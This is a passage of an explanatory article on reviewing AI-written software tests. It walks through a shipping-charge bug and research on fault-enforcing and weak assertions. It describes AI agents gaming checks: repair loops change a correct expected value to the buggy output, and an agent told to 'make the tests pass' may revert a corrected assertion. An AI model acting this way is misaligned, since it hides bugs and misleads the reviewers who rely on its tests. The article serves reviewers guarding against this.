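# Reviewing AI-written software tests: how to tell whether a passing suite reflects what the product does

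## What a passing test suite shows and what it leaves open

An automated software test is code that runs part of a program and checks the result. Developers collect tests into a suite, run it after each change, and take a failure as a sign that the change broke something. Writing tests by hand can take more than 15% of development time, according to earlier surveys cited in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks, now do part of this work and often write the tests in the same session as the code. A human reviewer then decides whether to accept both.

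The reviewer usually gets a set of changed files and a report that every test passes. That report looks the same whether the product works, the tests check very little, or the tests have recorded a bug as correct behaviour.

### The parts of a test

Chu and colleagues illustrate the parts of a test with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. A test supplies two numbers, say 3 and 7, calls the function and compares the answer with 7. The comparison is an assertion, which fails the test if what the program did differs from what the test's author expected. The expected answer comes from a test oracle, the testers' term for whatever they use to decide whether a result is right, which may be a written specification, a person who knows the business, a reference program, or an assertion that someone derived from one of these. A tester can tell which of two numbers is larger without looking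 anything up, but someone has to look up the rules for a tax calculation or a shipping charge.

Some functions depend on something a test cannot easily control, such as a network service. The test's author can replace it with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers and records how the program called it. Such a test runs quickly and reliably, but it never calls the real service, so a pass does not show whether the real service would have given those answers.

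Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. (A branch is one of the routes execution can take at a decision, such as the "yes" side of an "if".) Low coverage is informative, because no test can catch a bug in a line that never ran. High coverage is much less informative, because a test can execute a line without checking the result. Older test generators search for inputs that raise coverage, and Chu and colleagues note that this goal does not directly encode what the program is for.

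A pass therefore means that the program met the written expectations for the chosen inputs. The value of that result depends on where the expectations came from. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a generator that inspects existing code and keeps the tests that pass on it with one that works from requirements before any code exists. Both can produce a fully passing suite, but only the second suite contains information about the requirements that wasn't derived from the code.

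### A shipping charge with one missing character

Suppose a shop has this rule. Members get 10% off. If the goods then cost $50 or more, shipping is free; otherwise it is $5. A coding agent writes the following, where `price` is the list price and `member` is true or false:

```
goods = price * 0.9 if member else price
shipping = 0 if goods > 50 else 5
return goods + shipping
```

The second line has a bug. It compares with ">" where the rule requires ">=", so a customer whose goods cost exactly $50 pays for shipping that should be free. The agent also writes four tests, and all four pass:

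| Test | Price | Member? | Assertion | Faulty code returns | Correct code returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 100 | no | result == 100 | 100 | 100 |
| T2 | 20 | yes | result == 23 | 23 | 23 |
| T3 | 50 | no | result == 55 | 55 | 50 |
| T4 | 60 | yes | result > 0 | 54 | 54 |

Every test runs all three lines, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is also 100%, counting each side of the two conditions as a branch. T1 takes the non-member side and the free-shipping side, and T2 takes the other two. Those two tests alone would give full coverage, but neither triggers the bug. With prices in whole cents, the faulty and correct code give different results for only one input, a non-member's order of $50. A member's order can't land exactly on the boundary, because that would require a list price of $55.555…. T3 tests the $50 non-member order but still misses the bug because its expected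 value is wrong.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort tests into four classes by running each one twice, once on the faulty code and once on the correct code:

| Class | On the faulty code | On the correct code | In the shipping example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | price 50, non-member, result == 50 |
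| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | T3 |
| Weak | passes | passes | T1, T2, T4 |
| Invalid | fails | fails | price 50, non-member, result == 45 |

The invalid test in the last row gives a non-member the members' discount and agrees with neither version.

These classes apply to only one bug. T1 and T2 are weak against the missing "=", but they would catch many other mistakes. If the code charged everyone for shipping, T1 would get 105 and fail. If it left out the discount, T2 would get 25 and fail. T4 is a worse test overall because any positive number satisfies it, so a version that charged the member $600 would pass.

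T3 does active harm. If a developer later notices the bug and adds the missing "=", T3 will fail on the corrected code, and the developer will have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. Until then, T3 makes the wrong charge look intentional.

Charoosaei and colleagues can tell the classes apart because they have both versions of the program, but a reviewer has only one, and on that version T1 and T3 give the same result. Many test-generation tools make this problem worse. When a developer's new test fails, the developer asks whether the code or the test is wrong, but these tools usually treat the code as correct and repair or discard the test. If the code already contains a bug, keeping only passing tests removes every test that reveals it and leaves weak and fault-enforcing ones. In Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment on code with planted bugs, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered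 fault-revealing ones.

A suite can also leave part of a requirement untested. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without altering the original. A test that compares only the returned list can execute every line and pass even though the function alters the original. They also describe the opposite error, where a test rejects a correct program because it expects equal items in a particular order that the requirement never specified.

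### How often agents write tests, and how much code the tests reach

Most of the evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers and agents submit to a project for review. In the samples from 2025, about half of agents' pull requests changed tests. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) covers some 33,600 agent pull requests from popular GitHub projects. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,882 Java and Python pull requests from the same dataset, AIDev. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed tests.

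*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and largest comparison of agents with people. It covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026, and agents had a detectable part in 18,375 of them. Within a typical project, and for changes of equal size, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests changed test code, against 45.8% of the others. Across all projects the figures are closer, at 60.1% and 59.4%, but agents appear more often in projects that test less. The difference varies widely between projects, and in some the agent-supported pull requests changed test code less often than the others.

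Results vary more for commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request. In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) found 2,232 commits that added tests in ten TypeScript projects and attributed 16.4% of them to AI. The share ranged from 1.9% in a large Microsoft code library to 100% in a project with five contributors. The researchers chose the ten projects with the most AI test writing, so the 16.4% figure should not be taken as an estimate for software in general.

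Those tests may not run the new code. Dipongkor and colleagues ran each project's suite with and without the agent's test changes and measured what share of the pull request's new lines the tests executed. The agents' tests raised the average share from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. These gains came from a minority of pull requests, since coverage rose in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests with tests and 22.5% of the Python ones.

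The reasons differ by language. In 42.2% of the Java pull requests without a gain, existing tests already ran every new line. The same was true of only 8% in Python. About three quarters of the Python pull requests without a gain added tests, but these ran something other than the lines the agent had just written, so a reviewer cannot assume that a new test file runs the new code beside it. Error handling had the worst coverage, with 81% of the new Python lines in error-catching blocks not run by any test. The Java result rests on just 64 pull requests, and the team could build only 10 Java and 34 Python projects, so the direction of these findings is more reliable than the exact percentages.

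Yoshimoto and colleagues measured coverage of the whole project before and after each commit, which gives far smaller numbers. In the three projects where they could do this, AI-written tests changed statement coverage by an average of 0.072 percentage points in one, 0.030 in another and zero in the third. They conclude that agents match or exceed people on coverage, but those averages come from only 18, 28 and 13 AI commits, so the comparison is weak evidence.

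Human developers are not clearly better in this respect. In the 95 projects where Milanese and colleagues obtained coverage data, suites ran about half of the new program lines in pull requests that also changed tests, 51.3% with agents and 48.1% without, a difference that chance could explain. Agents did worse in pull requests that contained only tests. Their tests covered 44.5% of the classes they exercised, against 55.6% for people's, though just 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups. Agents were less likely than people to add test methods with no assertion or other explicit check in their own body (6.4% against 10.6%). Such a test fails only if the program crashes, but it raises coverage like any other. Part of this gap may reflect style, since developers somewhat more often move their checks into helper functions, which the count ignores.

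Agents also write temporary tests for their own use while they work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models from late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while MiniMax M2 created them in 98.6% and solved 61.0%. The files held more statements that print a value for the agent to look at than assertions that could fail, so an agent that has "written and run tests" may have mostly inspected its code's behavior rather than checked it. Changing the instructions to encourage or discourage test writing in four of the models changed the number of solved tasks by at most 13 in 500, which is within chance.

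### Why tests from the same session are weak evidence

Agents usually submit tests with the code in their pull requests. Haque and colleagues found that, depending on the agent, 58% to 96% of closed pull requests with tests included test files in the first submission and added none later.

In the shipping example, suppose the agent misread "$50 or more" as "more than $50". It would write ">" in the code and, by the same misreading, calculate that a $50 order should cost $55. Or suppose it read the rule correctly but mistyped the code, then ran the function to get the expected value for the test. That value would also be 55. T3 passes in both cases, but this isn't evidence that the code is correct, because the same mistake produced both the code and the expected value.

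Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five language models solve short Python exercises, kept only the wrong solutions, and favoured those with faults that were hard to detect. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code existed detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference. Both figures are low, partly because of the selection for difficult faults. Most of the models were the small, cheap members of their families, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the strongest agents of late 2026. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because a language model bases its output on the text already in its context, which here includes the bug.

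An earlier experiment suggests that AI-written tests mislead more through their expected values than through their inputs. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared models' success on their own test cases with their success on the official ones for the same problems. When a model supplied random inputs and a known correct solution supplied the answers, the model's own cases overstated its success by up to 5%. When the model wrote both inputs and answers, they overstated it by up to 40%, and some programs that failed the official tests passed the tests written by the same model. The inputs also differed between the two set-ups, so the expected values may not explain the whole difference. The models' own tests still caught some of their errors.

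Giving the tests to a different model helps less than one might hope. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that models from different providers tend to fail together on clear, self-contained tasks, where independent failures should be easiest to get. The correlation was weaker among stronger models, so a second model still provides some check. However, *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that test suites built mainly from model output missed bugs in human-written code far more often than bugs in model-written code, which matters when an agent works on a program that people wrote.

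The second model also needs a source other than the code. Liang and colleagues point out that a description generated from buggy code still derives from that code, even if the test writer sees nothing else. For example, the first agent might summarise its own function in the comment "free shipping over $50". A fresh model given only that comment will write a test that checks that a $50 order costs $55 with shipping, even if the product is supposed to ship $50 orders free.

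## Settling the expected behaviour before reading the tests

A reviewer can avoid repeating the agent's mistake by working out what the product should do before opening the test file, using a source that wasn't derived from the code. This takes more work than checking whether the tests look sensible, but it is worth doing because a model that can see the code tends to write expected values that match what the code already does, and wrong values tend to stay once merged.

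### How a bug turns into an expected value

When a language model has the shipping function in its prompt, the easiest way for it to get an expected value for the $50 order is to trace the code, which gives 55.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) made an early measurement of this pull in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* They showed four models a piece of Java code and a test, and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. They then planted a fault in the code and asked about the same assertion, which was still correct. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions beside correct code and 47% beside faulty code. When the team later repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, the figures were 92% and 65%. The newer model was much better overall, but its acceptance rate fell further when the code was faulty. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might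 be buggy didn't change the pattern.

Buggy code also affects the probabilities that models assign to tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) had three open models score tests written by various models. The score was the average log probability per token (a word or word fragment), given the code in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 gave fault-enforcing tests an average of −1.21 beside buggy code and −1.31 beside fixed code, so the bug made each token roughly 10% more probable. Fault-revealing tests were less probable beside buggy code, averaging −1.30 compared with −1.23 beside fixed code. The other two scorers showed the same pattern, and no model scored tests written by a model from the same developer.

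The usual practice of repairing or discarding failing tests adds a second source of error. Suppose the model writes the right test for the $50 order, with an expected value of 50. The tool passes the failure message (expected 50, got 55) back to the model, and the easiest repair is to change 50 to 55.

Repair has a legitimate use, since many generated tests fail only because they don't compile. When Zhao and colleagues sent error messages back to the models for three rounds, with buggy code in the prompt, the average model gained about 18 fault-revealing tests and 32 fault-enforcing ones. In their 2026 experiment on coding before testing, Konstantinou and colleagues used a safer loop that repaired compilation errors but left failing assertions alone. A person can then decide, for each failure, whether the code or the test is wrong.

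### Fault-enforcing tests in 145 pull requests

Charoosaei and colleagues measured what happens when a developer merges a faulty change and accepts whatever tests a model generates for it. They took 145 real pull requests from three Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). From these they made 60,780 mutants. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a different comparison sign, constant or return value. They made the changes in functions that the pull request had modified or in neighbouring methods.

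The researchers then dropped every mutant that the project's own tests caught, because a developer would have noticed that fault before merging. For each remaining mutant, they asked a model to write a test that could tell it from the original, and dropped the mutant if eight attempts failed. This removed changes that didn't affect behaviour, along with some faults that were hard to detect.

For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the difference between them. It had up to six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed. The researchers also kept tests that still failed at the end, and ran everything on both the faulty and the correct code:

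| Class of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

An ordinary tool would have discarded all the fault-revealing tests in this table, along with the invalid ones. A developer would have received only the tests that passed, and by these counts 21% of those were fault-enforcing in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

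The rates vary widely between pull requests. In 92 of the 145, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test. For SciPy the 95% interval runs from 8% to 26%, so the exact percentages are very uncertain. The imbalance is much more reliable, since every project had 3.5 to 6.5 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones.

Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected the program to raise an error. In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with default settings failed. The model wrote a test requiring that call to fail. A reviewer who knew only that the default settings should work could have rejected this test without studying the code, so tests that expect an error on ordinary input are worth checking early.

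Charoosaei and colleagues checked whether such tests survive by planting the same fault again in each later version of the project and rerunning the test. At the end of the history, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven of 2,480 ever came to detect their fault. The projects' own later tests caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

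The real developers never had these faults in their product, so no customer complained and nobody looked for the cause. The result shows that ordinary development doesn't remove a test that enforces a fault, but it doesn't show how long such a test would last once users started reporting the bug.

The team also accumulated faults by going through each project's pull requests in order and adding a randomly chosen fault, along with the test that enforced it, wherever one was available. Some versions contained more than 20 faults at once. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a test enforcing them. Even with other faults present, tests kept accepting their own faults in at least 99.6% of runs. The projects' own suites definitely caught 14% to 30% of the faults, and may have caught as many as 34% to 57%. Charoosaei and colleagues describe this as a deliberately adverse stress test, so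 it shows what could build up if nobody checked but provides little evidence of how many such faults real projects contain.

The main experiment has limits of the same kind. The faults were artificial, and the filters kept only those that the project's suite had missed and that a model could detect. No person reviewed any test before the simulated merge. All the tests came from one small model. A stronger model might notice more faults, but it may also be better at working out exactly what the faulty code returns.

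### What changes when the model can't see the code

Zhao and colleagues used real bugs and a wider range of models. They took the bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects that includes the buggy and the fixed version of each program. They chose 318 methods (functions that belong to a class) affected by 233 bugs and had 11 models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, write tests for them. They ran two of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

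The researchers varied what the prompt contained about the method's behaviour. The "description" in this experiment is a short text that the same model had written earlier from the buggy code, with instructions to state the method's purpose and not to quote the code. The figures are averages over all the models:

| What the model received | Fault-enforcing | Fault-revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
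| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description beside the buggy code | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Description only, written after a search for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to search it for bugs first | 3.85% | 3.06% |

These rates are lower than those from the 145 pull requests, but the two sets aren't comparable because Zhao and colleagues asked for a group of tests per method, about 11 on average, and most of those never touched the bug. When given the buggy code, the average model wrote at least one fault-enforcing test for 62 of the 318 methods and at least one fault-revealing test for 45.

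The fixed-code row shows that the models wrote nearly three times as many fault-revealing tests for the same methods when the prompt contained correct code instead of buggy code. Reviewers don't have the fixed code, so this row is only a comparison. The difference also means that studies which generate tests from correct code overstate how well the same models would find bugs.

Adding a description beside the buggy code made almost no difference, while removing the code helped. The likely reason is that the code is more precise. A test needs a definite value for a definite input, and the code supplies one for every input, while a description often leaves the value to be worked out. The model can still take its answer from the code when the prompt contains both, but it has to reason from the purpose when only the description is left. The last row of the table supports this explanation. Telling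 the models to look for bugs and write tests as if someone had fixed them did not change the fault-enforcing share as long as the code remained visible.

If the code is removed, the models need a description in its place. With neither, they wrote fewer fault-enforcing tests but also fewer fault-revealing ones. Only 57% of their tests passed on either version of the program, compared with 81% when they had a description, which suggests that many of the tests were guesses.

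A description written from faulty code can still lead to a correct test, as one of the bugs shows. The method `StringUtils.equals` should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java can store text in several types of object, and the buggy version reported that "abc" in one type differed from "abc" in another. Given the code, a model wrote a test requiring the answer "different". Given the description, which mentioned only comparing contents, the model wrote a test requiring "equal", which exposed the bug.

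The model could recover the right behaviour here because most programmers would expect it from a method called `equals`. Zhao and colleagues inspected 636 descriptions written after a search for bugs, half by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Of Gemini's descriptions, 15% kept the bug, 62% gave the correct behaviour and the rest contained neither. For Qwen, 21% kept the bug and 47% gave the correct behaviour. The 48 Gemini descriptions that kept the bug accounted for 24 of the model's 43 methods with fault-enforcing tests.

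A shop's shipping threshold is much harder to recover. No naming convention indicates whether an order of exactly $50 ships free, so a description written from the faulty code will probably keep the bug. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that models may lack the knowledge to infer intent in specialised or private systems. They also didn't compare their generated descriptions with specifications written by people. The sensible way to apply their result to business software is to give the test-writing model the original requirement and the function's name and inputs, but withhold the function's body.

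Tests generated this way sometimes fail on correct code. On the bug-free versions, 39% of the tests written from descriptions failed, compared with 37% of those written from code. A failure is therefore a reason to check the requirement before assuming the code has a bug.

Older figures for how far buggy code misleads models need some care. Zhao and colleagues point out that *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), an early attempt, counted every test that passed on the buggy code as misled. In their own data, 94% of such tests also passed on the fixed code. Most tested behaviour that the bug didn't affect.

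### Choosing a source for the expected result

A written requirement is usually the best place to start, because someone decided on it before the code was written or independently of it. It can still be out of date, or too vague to settle a particular case. The reviewer should also check that the agent didn't write it while coding. In earlier work cited by Konstantinou and colleagues (2024), developer-written documentation improved the accuracy of generated assertions by up to 20%, compared with about 10% for model-written documentation. Long comments with little content didn't help.

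Tickets are useful because they often contain an example of what went wrong. *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (2022) found that, in a sample of 300 Java projects, developers had added a median of 28% of the tests in a suite in response to bug reports. It also used a language model to turn bug reports into tests, and reproduced 251 Defects4J bugs, a third of those it tried. The model was much older than current ones, but the result shows that a report can contain enough information to write a test without consulting the code for the expected behaviour. However, a ticket gives only one person's view of one case. The reporter may have misunderstood the product, and a fix for that case may leave similar cases wrong.

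An earlier release can supply an exact answer for any input it accepts, so it is useful when a change shouldn't alter behaviour. Charoosaei and colleagues ran their fault-enforcing tests on the code from before each pull request, and in 99.8% of the comparable cases the earlier code didn't have the faulty behaviour, so comparing the two versions would have drawn attention to the difference. But a correct test of a new feature also fails on the old release, so the reviewer still has to know which differences were intended. Bugs already in the old release will also look like correct behaviour.

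A reference program is a separate implementation of the same rule, such as the finance department's spreadsheet or a slow but simple version of a fast algorithm. It can check thousands of inputs, including ones that nobody would think to work out by hand. It is useful only to the extent that its author worked independently, because if both programmers misread the rule the same way, the programs will agree on the wrong answer. The programs may also disagree when both answers are acceptable, for example in how they order equal items.

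General properties are statements that should hold for every correct result, such as "the output is sorted" or "the total is never negative". The reviewer doesn't need to know the exact answer to use them. *DeCon* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write such properties for short Python problems and used them to screen assertions written by other models. It first discarded any property that contradicted the worked examples in the problem description, which had about three examples per problem. The remaining properties caught about 64% of the wrong assertions and rejected 6.5% to 9.7% of the correct ones.

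The assertions came from models as old as Codex and GPT-3.5, and 62% of them were wrong, so the catch rate may not carry over to current agents. The worked examples are probably still useful, though. With GPT-4's properties, the assertions that survived the screening kept 99.3% of their ability to find faults. Without the check against examples, they kept only 74.3%, because good assertions were rejected for violating wrong properties. With GPT-3.5's properties, the figures were 96.4% and 22.5%. A few answers confirmed by a person can therefore keep a plausible but false property from eliminating many good assertions.

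The shipping rule shows that a property can be too weak to expose a bug, or can sound right and be false. "A member never pays more than a non-member for the same goods" is true under the rule, but also true of the faulty code, so it can't expose the bug. "More expensive goods never lead to a lower total" sounds just as reasonable, but it is false, because under the rule a non-member pays $54.99 for goods priced at $49.99 and only $50 for goods priced at $50. A test built on the second property would reject the correct program and accept some wrong ones.

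### Writing down the expected results

Once the reviewer has a source, the procedure is short:

1. With the test file closed, write a few inputs and their expected results from the requirement, ticket or documentation, or from the product owner's answer. Note the source beside each one.
2. Include the values on and next to every boundary, and list outcomes that must never happen.
3. Where the source allows two answers, write a question for the person who owns the rule.
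4. Open the test file and compare.

The order matters because a reviewer who sees "55" first may find a reason to think it is right. How often people overlook wrong assertions would have to be measured, but a reviewer who works out the answer first at least has their own number to compare with the one in the test.

For the shipping rule (10% off for members, then free shipping from $50 and $5 below that), three rows are enough to begin with. The reviewer fills in the last column only after opening the test file:

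| Price | Member? | Working from the rule | Expected total | Agent's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.99 | no | less than $50, so add $5 | 54.99 | none |
| 50 | no | $50 or more, so shipping is free | 50 | T3 expects 55 |
| 55 | yes | discount gives 49.50, so add $5 | 54.50 | none |

The second row contradicts T3. The reviewer rereads the rule, finds "or more", and concludes that the test is wrong. Changing T3's expected value to 50 makes it fail on the current code, and it should keep failing until someone replaces ">" with ">=". If the reviewer gives this fix to the agent, the instruction should be to correct the code to match the rule. An agent told only to "make the tests pass" could do so by changing the expected value back to 55. Mutation testing wouldn't have exposed T3, because it only makes changes to the current code and checks whether the tests then fail.

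The third row checks that the program applies the $50 limit after the discount. A program that compared the list price with the limit instead would give this member free shipping and charge $49.50. None of the agent's four tests covers this case, so they would all pass on that program too. The reviewer should ask for a new test.

The list of forbidden outcomes can be just as short. Shipping must never be anything other than $0 or $5, and an order whose goods total $50 or more after the discount must never be charged for shipping. The second rule also catches the bug if a test uses a total of exactly $50.

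The rule also leaves open whether the shop rounds the discounted price before checking it against the free-shipping limit. Suppose a member buys goods with a list price of $55.55, which the discount reduces to $49.995. If the shop rounds this to $50.00 before checking, shipping is free. If it checks first, the customer pays $5 for shipping. The agent's code checks first and never rounds, so it returns $54.995, a total that can't be paid because it includes a fraction of a cent. The reviewer should ask the product owner which policy is intended rather than guess as the agent did, and any test for this price should wait for the answer.

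This method covers only the cases that someone thinks to write down, and it repeats any mistake in the source. The reviewer can't work out every result by hand for a large change, so it makes sense to start with rules about money, access and data loss, where a wrong expected value would do the most harm. A reference program or properties can then cover more inputs.

### Tests that record current behaviour on purpose

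Sometimes a developer has good reason to copy expected values from the code. A developer who is refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, needs to know whether anything changes by accident. An old system may have no written requirements, and its customers may depend on behaviour that nobody specified. In these cases, the practical choice is to record what the program does now and compare that with what it does after each step. Language models are well suited to this work because they tend to follow the existing code. Konstantinou and colleagues similarly judged in 2024 that generated assertions were mainly suitable for detecting changes in behaviour.

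Mixing tests that record a program's current behaviour with tests of its requirements can lead developers to undo correct fixes. When a requirement test fails, the program is probably wrong, but when a test of current behaviour fails, it shows only that the program has changed, perhaps because someone repaired it. A developer who can't tell which kind of test has failed may reverse the repair.

The label should therefore be in the test itself, where the next developer will see it when the test fails. It should name the release that supplied the value and state that nobody has confirmed it against a requirement. If the reviewer already doubts the value, the label should include the doubt and a link to the open question. If the shop wanted to reorganise its checkout code before fixing the bug, it could keep T3 in this form:

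```
# RECORDS CURRENT BEHAVIOUR (release 4.2). Not a requirement.
# Doubtful: the shipping rule gives 50 here. See ticket 118.
def test_current_total_nonmember_50():
    assert total(50, member=False) == 55
```

The team can keep these tests in a separate folder or under a separate tag and report their results separately, so that readers of "all tests pass" don't count recordings as evidence that the product meets its requirements. When the product owner confirms a recorded value, the developer can move the test to the main suite and cite the requirement. If the owner rejects the value, as would happen with T3, the developer should correct it in the test in the same change that fixes the code. Once a refactoring is finished, the team can delete the recordings made only to support it, before someone mistakes them for requirements.

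## Reading the assertions, and how reliable such reading is

The reviewer's own list of expected results covers only a few inputs, and the agent may have written dozens of tests for others, so someone has to read those tests. Reading needs no special tools and is a quick way to find tests that check almost nothing, but it is much less reliable for finding wrong assertions. In an experiment with 86 programmers, described below, participants missed about half of the wrong assertions.

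### Reading one test

The reviewer can go through each test in four steps:

1. State the behaviour the test claims to check, as a sentence about the product. The test's name usually gives it.
2. Find the assertion. If there isn't one, the test can fail only when the program crashes.
3. Trace the expected value to its source, which should be the requirement and not the code.
4. Think of a wrong result that would still pass.

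T4 from the shipping example (`result > 0`) falls short at the third and fourth steps because its zero doesn't come from the shipping rule and almost any wrong total would pass. Asserting the correct total, 54, would fix it.

In the fourth step, it helps to imagine a program that does nothing. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives an example in which GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming mail in the document-management program paperless-ngx. GPT-5.4 chose a case where the program had already seen the messages. Its test asserted that the function returned 0, that a call count stayed at 0 and that there were two messages. All three assertions still passed when the benchmark replaced the function's body with `return 0`. The expected values were correct, but the suite also needed a case with a new message, where doing nothing would be a mistake. *SWE Atlas*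 found that agents often test what a function should do, but rarely what it must not do or what must stay unchanged.

### Assertions that let wrong results through

In the examples below, `total` is the shipping function. It still contains the bug, so it returns 55 for a non-member's $50 order instead of the 50 the rule requires. Every test below passes despite the bug.

The weakest assertions check only that there is a result, or that it is positive:

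```
assert total(50, member=False) is not None
assert total(50, member=False) > 0
```

Tests of command-line programs can also assert too little. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild programs from scratch, includes examples written by a model. One test requested a program's help text and checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. Another requested a list and checked that the output contained an asterisk. A third accepted either of two outputs, though only one was correct.

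A test can look much stricter and still repeat the code's mistake, if it calculates the expected value with the same formula:

```
price = 50
expected = price + (0 if price > 50 else 5)
assert total(price, member=False) == expected
```

The agent has copied the ">" into the test, so both sides of the assertion equal 55. The reviewer should ask for a literal expected value, worked out from the rule.

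The next test has the right number but can't fail:

```
try:
    assert total(50, member=False) == 50
except Exception:
    pass
```

In Python, a failed assertion raises an exception. This test catches the exception and discards it, so the test runner records a pass. An assertion inside an `if` or a loop also never runs if the condition is false or the list is empty. The reviewer should check that the assertion is guaranteed to run at least once.

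Some tests print the value instead of checking it:

```
print("Total for a $50 order:", total(50, member=False))
```

In the temporary test files that Chen and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 such print statements and five assertions per solved task. If such a file ends up in the permanent suite, nobody will read what it prints.

One-way conditions are harder to notice:

```
for price in [20, 50, 100]:
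    shipping = total(price, member=False) - price
    if shipping == 0:
        assert price >= 50
```

This test misses the bug because it checks that every customer with free shipping qualified for it, but not that every customer who qualified received it. The rule requires both, so the last two lines should be `assert (shipping == 0) == (price >= 50)`, which fails at $50 and exposes the bug.

A loose tolerance can hide the same bug:

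```
assert abs(total(50, member=False) - 50) <= 5
```

Tolerances are useful because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. But the tolerance for a price should be smaller than a cent, and here it equals the shipping charge.

Snapshot tests save the program's output to a file and compare later outputs with it. A snapshot that someone has read and checked can be a strong test, because it compares the whole output. If the agent created the file and nobody read it, the snapshot only records current behaviour. In the worst version, the test writes the file itself immediately before the comparison:

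```
save("receipt.txt", receipt(50))
assert receipt(50) == load("receipt.txt")
```

As long as the program gives the same output twice, this passes whatever the receipt contains.

### How common weak assertions are

Two large studies of agents' pull requests seem to disagree about how strong agents' assertions are. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) searched 86,156 sets of changes to test files and found that 80.2% had no assertions or only weak ones, such as checks that a value exists or that the program called a mock. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) analysed Python test files and classed 85.4% of agents' assertions as strong, close to the 88.1% for people's.

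Banik and colleagues counted changes to files, so a file with no assertions counted toward the weak share, whereas Jhanglani and colleagues counted individual assertions, so such a file didn't affect their results. The 80.2% figure also includes edits to existing files, which may already have had strong assertions outside the changed lines. For newly created files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code, in data that ends in July 2025. Jhanglani and colleagues defined strong assertions generously enough to include `assertTrue(x > 5)`, so T4 would qualify if the agent wrote it that way.

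Both studies classify assertions by their form. T3 has a strong form because it compares the result with an exact value, but that value is wrong. These figures therefore measure how often agents write something that looks like a real check, but not how often the check is right.

Software can recognise an assertion's form, so a team can give this part of the reading to a linter, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns. *ProgramBench*'s linter has 21 rules covering most of the patterns above. *ProgramBench* combined it with trial runs on the real program and on a dummy program, and had the agent revise the tests that failed these checks. The average share of tests that the dummy passed fell from 18.5% to 3.7%. The paper doesn't report how much of the improvement came from the linter alone.

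### An experiment with 86 programmers

A linter can't tell that T3 should expect 50. The reviewer has to compare the assertion with the intended behaviour. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, with Yuriy Brun and Madeline Endres, 2026) measured how well people do this.

The researchers recruited 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, through US universities and software companies. In an online survey, each participant received ten items. Each item contained a short function, its written description and one assertion about its result, and most also had a comment explaining the assertion. The researchers told participants to assume that the function was correct. Participants then judged whether the assertion was correct, rated how completely it described the function's behaviour, and gave their confidence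 on a scale from 0 to 5.

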